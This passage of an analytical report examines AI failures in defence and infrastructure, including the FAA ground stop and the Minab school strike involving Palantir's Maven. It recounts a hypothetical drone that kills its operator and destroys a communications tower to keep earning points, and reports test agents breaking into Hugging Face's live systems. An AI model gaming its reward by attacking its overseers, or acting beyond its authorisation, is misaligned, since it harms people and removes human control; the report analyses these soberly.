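# Observed AI failures in defence and critical infrastructure, and what they show about catastrophic risk

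## What would count as a serious AI failure

Armed forces and essential services now use artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work. Militaries use it to sort surveillance footage and propose targets, grid companies to forecast demand, and hospitals to flag patients at risk. These systems sometimes fail, and people sometimes use AI to attack the same institutions. Governments, researchers and campaigners have therefore started to collect cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, but they disagree about what the cases prove.

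One side holds that serious harm is already visible. In 2023 the AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* pointed to the Israeli military's use of target-selection systems in Gaza, where human life is directly at stake. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded from a recent run of reports that the public should be afraid and regulators aggressive, and Globaia's online catalogue *Already Happening* lists 147 real incidents. Sceptics reply that the gravest harms remain hypothetical. Daryl Flack of the security firm Avella, quoted in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, warned against treating demonstrations under controlled conditions as evidence that AI is about to escape human control. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that analysts should examine demonstrated capability, likelihood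 and consequence separately, because the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

The two camps are often talking about different events. AI Now's examples include people kept in custody partly because of an algorithm, while the practitioners in ITPro are mostly answering claims about human extinction and nuclear launch. Both could be right, because whether serious AI harm "has happened" depends on what counts as AI, what counts as harm and how bad the harm must be to count as serious.

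### Learned models and older automation

Many later documents rely on the legal definition of an AI system in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of that definition, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may or may not adapt after release.

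The key word is "infers", and a spam filter shows its usual meaning. Engineers give a program thousands of emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rule that the finished model applies. In older automation, a person writes the rule and the machine carries it out. For example, a protective relay on a power line opens a circuit breaker whenever the current passes a limit that an engineer chose. If the relay opens the breaker at the wrong moment, an investigator can look for the wrong number or the wrong line of code, but a learned model may have no such line to find.

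Several famous accidents cited in arguments about AI involved systems that followed only human-written rules. These accidents are good evidence about what happens when people hand a fast decision to a machine, and some of that applies to AI. But they tell us nothing about weaknesses specific to learned models, such as erratic output on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The boundary between AI and other software is still untidy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, count expert systems as AI, although these reason from knowledge entered by human specialists and need not learn from data. The guidelines exclude a chess program that searches moves by fixed rules and, more surprisingly, machine learning that predicts traffic on a satellite network to allocate bandwidth. One reason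 they give for such exclusions is that long-established use suggests mere "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called this reasoning bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that a technique's age should be irrelevant. The objection is a good one for judging accidents, because a learned model that drops a satellite link has failed as a learned model, whatever its legal label.

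### Defence deployments and critical infrastructure

A defence deployment begins when armed forces, or a ministry or contractor working for them, start using a system for its real job, whether that is targeting, logistics, maintenance or translating intercepted messages. A trial on a firing range is not a deployment, even if the same software is later used at the front, because engineers in a trial are looking for failures and have people standing by to stop them.

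European law offers little help in defining a serious AI failure in defence. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The July 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps this exclusion. If a purely military drone killed the wrong people, it would not be a "serious incident" under the Act, however many people died.

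Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, communications and health care, whose failure would endanger a population or an economy. Some countries also include finance and elections. The EU's legal definition also covers any asset, facility, equipment or network that an essential service needs, so a single substation can qualify.

The most important distinction within a utility is between information technology (IT), which handles email, bills and customer records, and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves. An intruder in a water company's billing system can steal data and money. To change what comes out of the tap, the intruder has to reach the OT, which often sits on a separate network and takes specialist knowledge to operate. This separation doesn't fully protect the plant, because a company that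 no longer trusts its office network may shut the plant down as a precaution. A headline about "an attack on a power company" can describe either sort of intrusion, though the two indicate very different levels of physical danger.

### Incident, hazard, serious incident

Most policy documents now borrow their definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led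 to such harm, which includes near misses.

The AI Act sets a higher bar. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs of irreversible disruption, including contaminated water or soil, the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available, and a disabled substation that would take years to replace.

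An invented case shows how the OECD and EU terms differ. A water company lets a learned model control the pumps for a town of 40,000 people. The model misreads a faulty pressure sensor and sends a command to stop every pump. If the engineer on shift cancels the command, the event is a hazard in the OECD's terms and not an incident under either definition. If nobody cancels it and the town loses water for six hours, but the pumps then restart and no one falls ill, the event is an OECD incident. It is not a serious incident under the EU definition, because the disruption, even if serious, was reversible. If the sudden stop instead sends a pressure wave through the station and wrecks pumps that take a year to replace, the event meets the EU definition as well. If the same events happened at an army base with its own water supply and a system that serves only the military, the Act would not apply,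 but the OECD's definition still would.

The Commission's draft guidance treats damage to property as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. One burnt-out pump at the same company could therefore count as a serious incident even if a spare kept the water flowing, while a six-hour outage for the whole town might not. This makes the legal definition of "serious" an unreliable guide to how much people suffered. The Act also won't produce many cases soon, because its obligations for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

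### Four routes to harm

AI can lead to harm through malfunction, overreliance, misuse or unauthorised action by an AI agent. These harms are evidence for quite different arguments, and a single total would mix them.

The pumps in the example stopped because of a malfunction, meaning that an AI system did something its operators did not intend or its specification does not allow. The Commission's examples of malfunctions range from misclassification to downtime. Malfunctions are evidence about reliability: they suggest that a system was not ready for its job or that the sensor needed a backup, and the remedy is mostly ordinary engineering. Even a large number of them would not show that humans are losing control of AI. They are relevant to catastrophic risk mainly where many operators run the same model, because one defect could then affect all of them at once.

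Overreliance is a human failure in which people trust an AI system to do a check that it does not do, or accept its output without the review it needs. In one of the European Commission's examples of indirect causation, a system rates a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece in Live Science, argues that the main worry is incomplete systems with narrow objectives rather than the cleverest ones. How much damage an incomplete system does depends a good deal on how far people trust it. Cases of overreliance are evidence about organisations, their staffing and their time pressure. A more accurate model may not cure the problem, because people have less reason to look for errors as errors become rarer.

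In misuse cases, the AI works and a person deliberately uses it to cause harm. The better the model, the more harm that person can do. Misuse cases therefore show what models can do, who can obtain powerful ones, and how well targets can defend themselves. Reliability testing does not help against misuse. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea of AI with its own motives, but it accepts that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". The definitions also differ on misuse. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as a form of "use", so it can produce an AI incident. The Commission's draft would limit causation to intended purposes and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which may leave out an attacker who uses a general-purpose model against a power station.

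The remaining category is unauthorised action by an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent acts without authorisation when it takes a step that nobody with the authority to approve it has approved, such as entering a computer outside its assignment. Strictly speaking, this is also a malfunction, since no operator intended it, but it needs separate treatment because the agent may be performing very competently. In 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Globaia classes the event as an incident rather than a hazard because real systems were compromised, which seems correct under the OECD's wording.

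Writers in Breakthrough Journal see little sign that those agents acted of their own volition. They may be right, but the classification depends on whether anyone had authorised the action, not on volition. The next question is whether people could have stopped it. Of the four routes, this one bears most directly on arguments about loss of human control, and at least one legislature treats it as grave even before anyone is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law SB 53 requires no injury when an advanced model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in is still a long way from physical destruction. Mark Molyneux of the data-protection company Commvault told ITPro that real-world barriers stand between generating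 an instruction and carrying it out.

### Five levels of severity

The OECD's and the EU's terms are too coarse to compare a break-in with a blackout. The five levels in the table were devised for this report and have no official standing. They rank events by what happened, regardless of how far AI was responsible.

| Level | What happened | Example, using the invented water company |
|---|---|---|
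| 1 | Failure confined to a test | During a trial, the model shuts down simulated pumps |
| 2 | Unauthorised access or damaged equipment | An intruder uses AI to enter the billing network, or a pump burns out while a spare keeps the water on |
| 3 | Interrupted service | The town has no water for six hours |
| 4 | Deaths, or serious and irreversible disruption | A wrong chemical dose kills a resident, or the pumping station takes years to rebuild |
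| 5 | Catastrophe | Water and power fail across a country for weeks, and many thousands die |

The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, and the gap between levels 4 and 5 is by far the largest. Catastrophic risk means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass casualties across a society or worse, including an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Legislators have occasionally tried to put a number on harm of this order. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage, before the final text adopted California's definition instead. The OECD defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. That category is broader than level 5 because it includes local disasters, such as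 the ruin of one small town.

Level 4 begins with a single death. The abandoned New York threshold was 100 deaths, a toll that an air crash can reach while the country keeps working. Ten thousand deaths would be a hundred times higher again. After a level 4 event, ambulances, engineers and spare parts arrive from undamaged places. Level 5 also differs in kind, requiring harm that this help cannot keep up with because the damage strikes many places at once, keeps spreading, or makes control impossible to recover.

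A proven level 4 case would show that AI can contribute to deaths. Anyone who argues from it to level 5 also has to explain how the harm would spread or repeat faster than people could respond. Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and this could happen fast enough if the failures came close together. A hundred outages in a hundred towns could be a national emergency if they all happened in one night, whereas over ten years they would be an expensive record of bad engineering.

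## How to tell whether AI caused an event

An outage or a shootdown can count as evidence about AI only after someone shows that AI was involved. This usually takes longer than finding out how bad the event was. Airlines can count cancelled flights within a day, but people may argue for months over who or what caused the cancellations, and the first public explanation is often wrong.

Suppose the invented water company hands its pumps to a learned model on a Monday, and on Wednesday the town's taps run dry. An investigator would need to answer four questions, in this order:

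1. Was an AI system running? A contract or a press release doesn't prove it. The company may have bought the model and left it switched off, or its "AI" may be an old controller that follows fixed rules.
2. Where was it in the chain of events? The investigator works backwards from the dry taps to the stopped pumps, then to the stop command, then to whoever or whatever issued it. A model that only forecasts next month's demand is probably nowhere in that chain.
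3. Would the outcome have been different without it? Lawyers call this the but-for test. If a power cut would have stopped the pumps at the same minute anyway, the model's bad command changed nothing.
4. Would a different human check have stopped it? Perhaps an engineer saw the command and waved it through, or perhaps the company had left nobody on shift to see it.

The but-for test is the hardest to apply. It should compare the AI with whatever would have done the job instead, and an older controller might have misread the same faulty sensor. Engineers can sometimes settle this by feeding the recorded inputs back into the model, but they need the exact version that was running at the time, and vendors update models without changing their names. The test also counts too many things as causes, since the outage would not have happened without the manager who bought the model. The question about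 human checks helps show how much of the event to attribute to the AI and how much to the people around it.

The answers lead to one of five grades of AI role.

| AI role | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No AI system was running in the operation that failed | A reliable account of which systems were running |
| Present without effect | AI was running, but the event would have unfolded in much the same way without it | Logs or an inquiry that trace the failure to something else |
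| Contributing | Without the AI the harm would have been avoidable or clearly milder, but a human decision or another fault mattered at least as much | Logs of the AI's output, and testimony about what people did with it |
| Main cause | The AI's own output or action mattered more than any human decision or other fault | Logs, the exact model version and, ideally, an independent inquiry that has replayed the event |
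| Unknown | The evidence fits two or more of the other grades | None: the records are missing, secret or in dispute |

The best evidence is the system's logs, which are time-stamped records of what it received and sent out, but they usually belong to the company whose conduct is in question. Operators can explain what they saw on the screen and whether they would have acted the same way without it, but they may want to protect their jobs. An official inquiry can compel companies to hand over logs and operators to testify, but inquiries are slow.

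Calling AI the "main cause" of an event does not determine who is to blame. If a water company gave a model full control and sent its engineers home, AI would be the main cause of the next failure, but the company would still be responsible for it.

### The drone that turned on its operator

One of the best-known stories about military AI fails at the first question. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision on every strike. Hamilton said that when the operator refused some strikes, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. He said its trainers then penalised it for this, so it destroyed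 the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The society published a summary, and newspapers around the world reported an experiment that had gone wrong. An Air Force spokesperson told the news site Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never tried.

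If that is right, AI played no role and the story does not reach even level 1, since there was no test to fail. The denial comes from the organisation with the most to lose, and outsiders can't search classified test records. Hamilton's retraction is better evidence, and nobody appears to have come forward with a date, a piece of software or a second witness. The thought experiment makes a fair point about software that pursues a score in ways its designers did not want, but it is an argument about what could happen, and people who cite it as a real event are claiming evidence they don't have.

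### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* points out that the early statements did not specify whether the weapons came from the ground or from another aircraft. Some commentators blamed automated air defences, a reasonable guess, since Patriot missile batteries had shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

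A day later the Wall Street Journal instead blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, a fighter with a pilot on board. Its three sources, all familiar with the investigation's first findings, said the fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* reports that Reuters could not independently verify this. However, the visible damage fits the newspaper's account. Infostart's *Iráni háború* (2026) describes footage of the jets falling with their tail sections missing and their engines on fire, as one might expect from air-to-air missiles.

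The human pilot's role rules out the simplest AI explanation, in which a battery picks its own target and fires, but it doesn't quite rule out AI earlier in the chain of decisions. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, the Journal's sources said the pilot mistook the F-15s for enemy aircraft, and that Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, classed the jets as hostile when they appeared on radar. The reports leave open whether any software contributed to that mistake. Armed forces have long used coded radio replies to tell friend from foe, which doesn't require a learned model, and none of the press accounts mentions such a model.

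No findings from the investigation appear to be public. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, was listing the jets as friendly-fire losses. We can tell from this which side fired, but not why. The event is level 2 because equipment was destroyed but nobody died. AI's role is unknown, although "absent" seems by far the most likely answer.

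### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. On 10 November 2026 it extended a new AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its regional control centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest better routes. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that specialists near Washington send its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers for consideration. The tool does not direct aircraft. Members of Congress had nevertheless asked in October for a pause and an audit of the software.

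Three days after the expansion, radio and radar data became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m., the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some radios and radar feeds kept working throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. The count for the first day is uncertain. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives 12,462 cancellations from the FAA and 9,132 from the tracking site FlightAware, and not all of them resulted from the stop. The event was level 3 on any of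 these figures.

People suspected SMART within hours. Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked whether the timing was a coincidence, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a reporter that officials were looking at the tool. SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection the same day. On 14 November, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related" but that the precise technical cause was still unknown (The Tribune, *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage*).

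Investigators traced the trouble to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router there as part of a move from copper lines to optical fibre. A first attempt on 21 October failed. When a technician returned on 13 November, Bedford told Congress, the main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about. The router did not configure properly, and the technician "ultimately forced it through". Messages then flooded over a backup copper line into the rest of the network, where older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio became unreliable for controllers hundreds of miles away.

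The parties still disagree about whose fault this was. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a loop of data, while Bedford put more weight on the bad fibre line, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two makes of router. Cisco, which made one of them, replied in its post-mortem that L3Harris had put the other make, Juniper, in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, said its product had worked as L3Harris configured it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

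They also disagree about the logs. Duffy told the Senate panel, "I can't get the logs because they own it" (The Straits Times, *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, 2026). L3Harris answered that FAA officials had full access and had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if the company let officials read the logs but did not hand over copies. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight.

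This dispute helps show whether AI was responsible, because L3Harris had a strong incentive to blame another company's software, yet in the published accounts neither it nor Cisco nor Hewlett Packard Enterprise blames SMART. The recovery also points away from SMART, since the network stabilised after technicians cut off El Dorado and a second suspect site in Texas. This is not quite proof, because removing one of two joint causes also ends a failure, and SMART might in principle have used up spare capacity that would otherwise have absorbed the flood. In *Three Days After Expanding Its SMART Planning Platform Nationwide*, Barrientos suggests comparing network traffic before and after 10 November, but nobody has published that comparison. Still, the known fault seems sufficient to explain the failure without SMART, and a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic in much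 the same way in 2009. Unless the inspector general finds otherwise, AI was present but had no effect on the failure.

People could have stopped this failure at several points. L3Harris could have tested that exact router set-up beforehand, the technician could have given up when the configuration failed, and the FAA could have scheduled the work for a quieter time than a Friday afternoon. Duffy said his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace.

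A less direct AI explanation also circulated. On the evening of the stop, Mullin said that new security patches seemed to have overwhelmed the routers (McCrory, *Nationwide FAA ground stop lifted as White House rules out 'nefarious act'*). Specialists later told The Guardian that AI models were finding software flaws faster than companies could safely repair them (*Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears*, 2026). Hurried patching could well cause outages, and AI would then be an indirect contributing factor. This explanation does not fit El Dorado, where the later accounts describe a planned equipment upgrade that L3Harris had first attempted three weeks earlier.

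### Why early attributions go wrong

Public interest in AI makes people more likely to blame a new AI tool for an outage. But if an operator launched one such tool a month, about one outage in ten would start in the three days after a launch by chance alone. The cause people suspect first also changes over time. When a failure grounded US flights in 2023, people feared a cyberattack, but WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the FAA eventually traced it to contract workers who had accidentally deleted critical files.

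Vendors have a motive to deny that their AI caused an event, because an admission can bring lawsuits and lost contracts. Air Space Intelligence's denial about the ground stop seems to have been correct, but the company issued it before anyone knew the cause, and it would have had the same motive to deny a real fault. Such denials deserve little weight either way. An account that hurts the person giving it, such as Hamilton's retraction, deserves more weight.

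Officials' interests are harder to read because they can have several at once. Duffy and Bedford had unveiled SMART in September as part of an $875 million programme, so they had a reason to clear it of blame. They also wanted money from Congress to replace old equipment. On the night of the stop, Duffy blamed ageing infrastructure and appealed for funds, and he later nearly doubled his request to $50 billion. The equipment was old, and a review for the FAA had called the network obsolete in 2023. By December, though, Duffy was telling senators that "this was our vendor's error". An official in a different position might prefer to blame an algorithm for a decision that a person made, to protect that person's career.

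Military secrecy makes both false accusations and false denials hard to disprove. Outsiders could not check Hamilton's story when he told it, and they can't check whether software played any part in the mistake over Kuwait. Claims about AI in the strike on Minab, in Iran, are hard to check for the same reason.

Early stories about the drone, the jets and the ground stop all gave AI too much of the blame. People examined AI's role in these cases because they already suspected it, so the cases don't show that AI gets too much blame more often than too little. If a model gives a tired operator a bad recommendation and the company records the result as operator error, people may never suspect the model or ask for the logs.

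## AI that helps choose military targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. People approved the strikes, but they did much of the preparation in the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program that the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. One strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials, Palantir and United Nations experts have since explained the mistake differently, and they disagree widely about how much the software was to blame.

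### How Maven works

Maven's purpose is to cope with too much information. Drones and satellites produce more pictures than analysts can look at, and the report that would explain a picture often sits in another system. Descriptions of Maven in Military Times and by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggest that a target passes through roughly six steps:

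1. Maven takes in data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* puts the number of inputs at more than 150.
2. It fuses the data, which means that it matches records about the same place and shows them together. A planner who clicks on a building might see last week's photograph, a radar track and an intelligence report from years ago.
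3. It classifies objects. Image-recognition models mark a shape as a launcher, say, or a truck.
4. It ranks possible targets by importance. Military Times reports that Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic, does part of the ranking. Albergotti describes a smaller job for Claude, which scans and summarises documents.
5. It proposes an attack, down to the munitions and the fuel, and can draft a legal justification for it.
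6. People review the proposal. According to The New Indian Express, they include intelligence and imagery specialists, lawyers, and "targeteers", who prepare targets for a living. A commander then decides whether to strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans keep the final say over what to attack and when. None of the published accounts contradicts him. But human approval prevents mistakes only to the extent that the reviewer can find them. A lawyer who reads an entry listing a building as a naval headquarters can judge whether the law permits an attack on a naval headquarters, but can't tell from the entry if the building has since become something else.

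Published figures on Maven's accuracy are few and fairly old. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, said the program had been trained on the wrong data. Inflated confidence scores are especially dangerous when reviewers are in a hurry, because they will probably focus on the items with low scores.

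These figures measure how well software recognises things in pictures, such as a vehicle under trees. They have little bearing on a building whose location is already known. Albergotti explains that the base in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance, probably from a list that Central Command has built up over decades. Such a target has already been identified, and if the identification is wrong, better image recognition won't help unless somebody uses the software to look at the building again.

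### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted buildings and a football field. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

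The main US target database, MIDB, nevertheless still listed the building as an IRGC facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

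The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But given what commercial images from 2018 contain, images of that age should have shown it. The images on file may have been older than reported, or the people who examined them may have looked at the roof and ignored the yard.

Accounts also differ on what planners believed they were attacking. In March a person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was on the approved list as a factory. Another person mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Officials later spoke of an IRGC facility, and the UN experts referred to intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Some of these accounts are compatible, since planners might attack a listed military building because they expect to find a commander in it, but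 the factory account is harder to reconcile with the others.

Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving Central Command only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Staff used to spend hours on work such as checking whether each proposed target suited the aims of an operation. With Maven they did much of this in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all of their records before the strikes began, and one of CNN's sources described the information behind the mistake as "obviously old".

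Two other safeguards were weak or missing. Central Command had a team that assessed which civilians were near a target and looked for less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had cut this team from ten people to one, and it did not review the Minab site. A separate Pentagon office updated the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship until cuts stopped that work. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the lists were well known to be out of date (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*).

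Specialists could also check the intelligence behind a target, in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff believed Maven would flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Nobody has identified a Maven function that did this at the time. If the officials are right, this was a clear case of overreliance on Maven.

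On the morning of the strike, teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to come and collect their children. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after driving away with his ten-year-old son. Weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have.

### Why the death tolls differ

The first death tolls were low because rescuers were still searching the rubble. Iranian news outlets announced five deaths that afternoon and expected the number to rise. By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a state media figure of at least 175, and an expert gave the same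 figure at a United Nations meeting. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported Iranian claims as high as 180 and quoted a journalist who said that no one outside the regime had confirmed them.

Outsiders could do little to check the total. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the opening day of the war, and families feared punishment for talking. The government did not publish a list of names, though it made the total a symbol, and Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168".

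The most dependable count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. Its researchers spent months reviewing public material and identified by name 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. A named list can still contain mistakes, but other people can check it name by name, which they can't do with a total from state television. The strike is level 4 on any of these figures.

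### Four accounts of the mistake

| Account | Who gave it | What they blame | What they say about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, in Albergotti's article | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | AI did not cause the error |
| September 2026, in Bloomberg's report | More than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry | An old classification, a compressed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff | Some staff relied on Maven too heavily |
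| September 2026, from Palantir | A company spokesperson | Nobody by name, but the company says the underlying data are not its responsibility | There is no evidence that the software was at fault |
| September 2026, from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran | Independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council | A reckless failure to verify the target | The reported findings concern the duty to verify, not the software |

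The March account and Bloomberg's conflict less than they seem to. Both trace the original mistake to people who did not correct a record. Albergotti's sources were mainly explaining how the school came to be on the list, and AI seems to have had no part in that. The inquiry also had to explain why nobody took the school off the list, and Bloomberg's sources cited the hurry, the staff cuts and the excessive trust in Maven as reasons.

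Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may well be true of some AI system with the right instructions, but it is a weaker defence of the process the military actually used, in which Maven was available and the school stayed on the list.

Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its sources spoke later and some had worked on the inquiry. But they were anonymous and may have wanted to put some of the blame on Maven. The inquiry's report would help settle the matter. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest, although the work had been nearly complete for months. Both chambers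 of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. This is a good answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but not to the charge that users relied on it too much, which can happen even if the software has no defects. The same people observed that users can come to expect things of an AI system that its contract does not require.

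Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, citing a single source, that Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. If this is accurate, the check that staff had expected was at least technically possible. It would help to know what Maven displayed about the age of the Minab entry. If the screen prominently showed "last verified 2012", most of the responsibility would fall on the people reading it. More of it would fall on the designers if the screen only labelled the site as military, with no sign of doubt.

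The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and recklessly went ahead. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. President Trump had said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible, although an initial American military investigation had already found that it probably was.

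### How far AI was responsible

"Contributing" is the best provisional grade for AI's role at Minab. An AI system was running in the operation. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The wrong classification came before Maven's involvement, and the decision to strike came after it.

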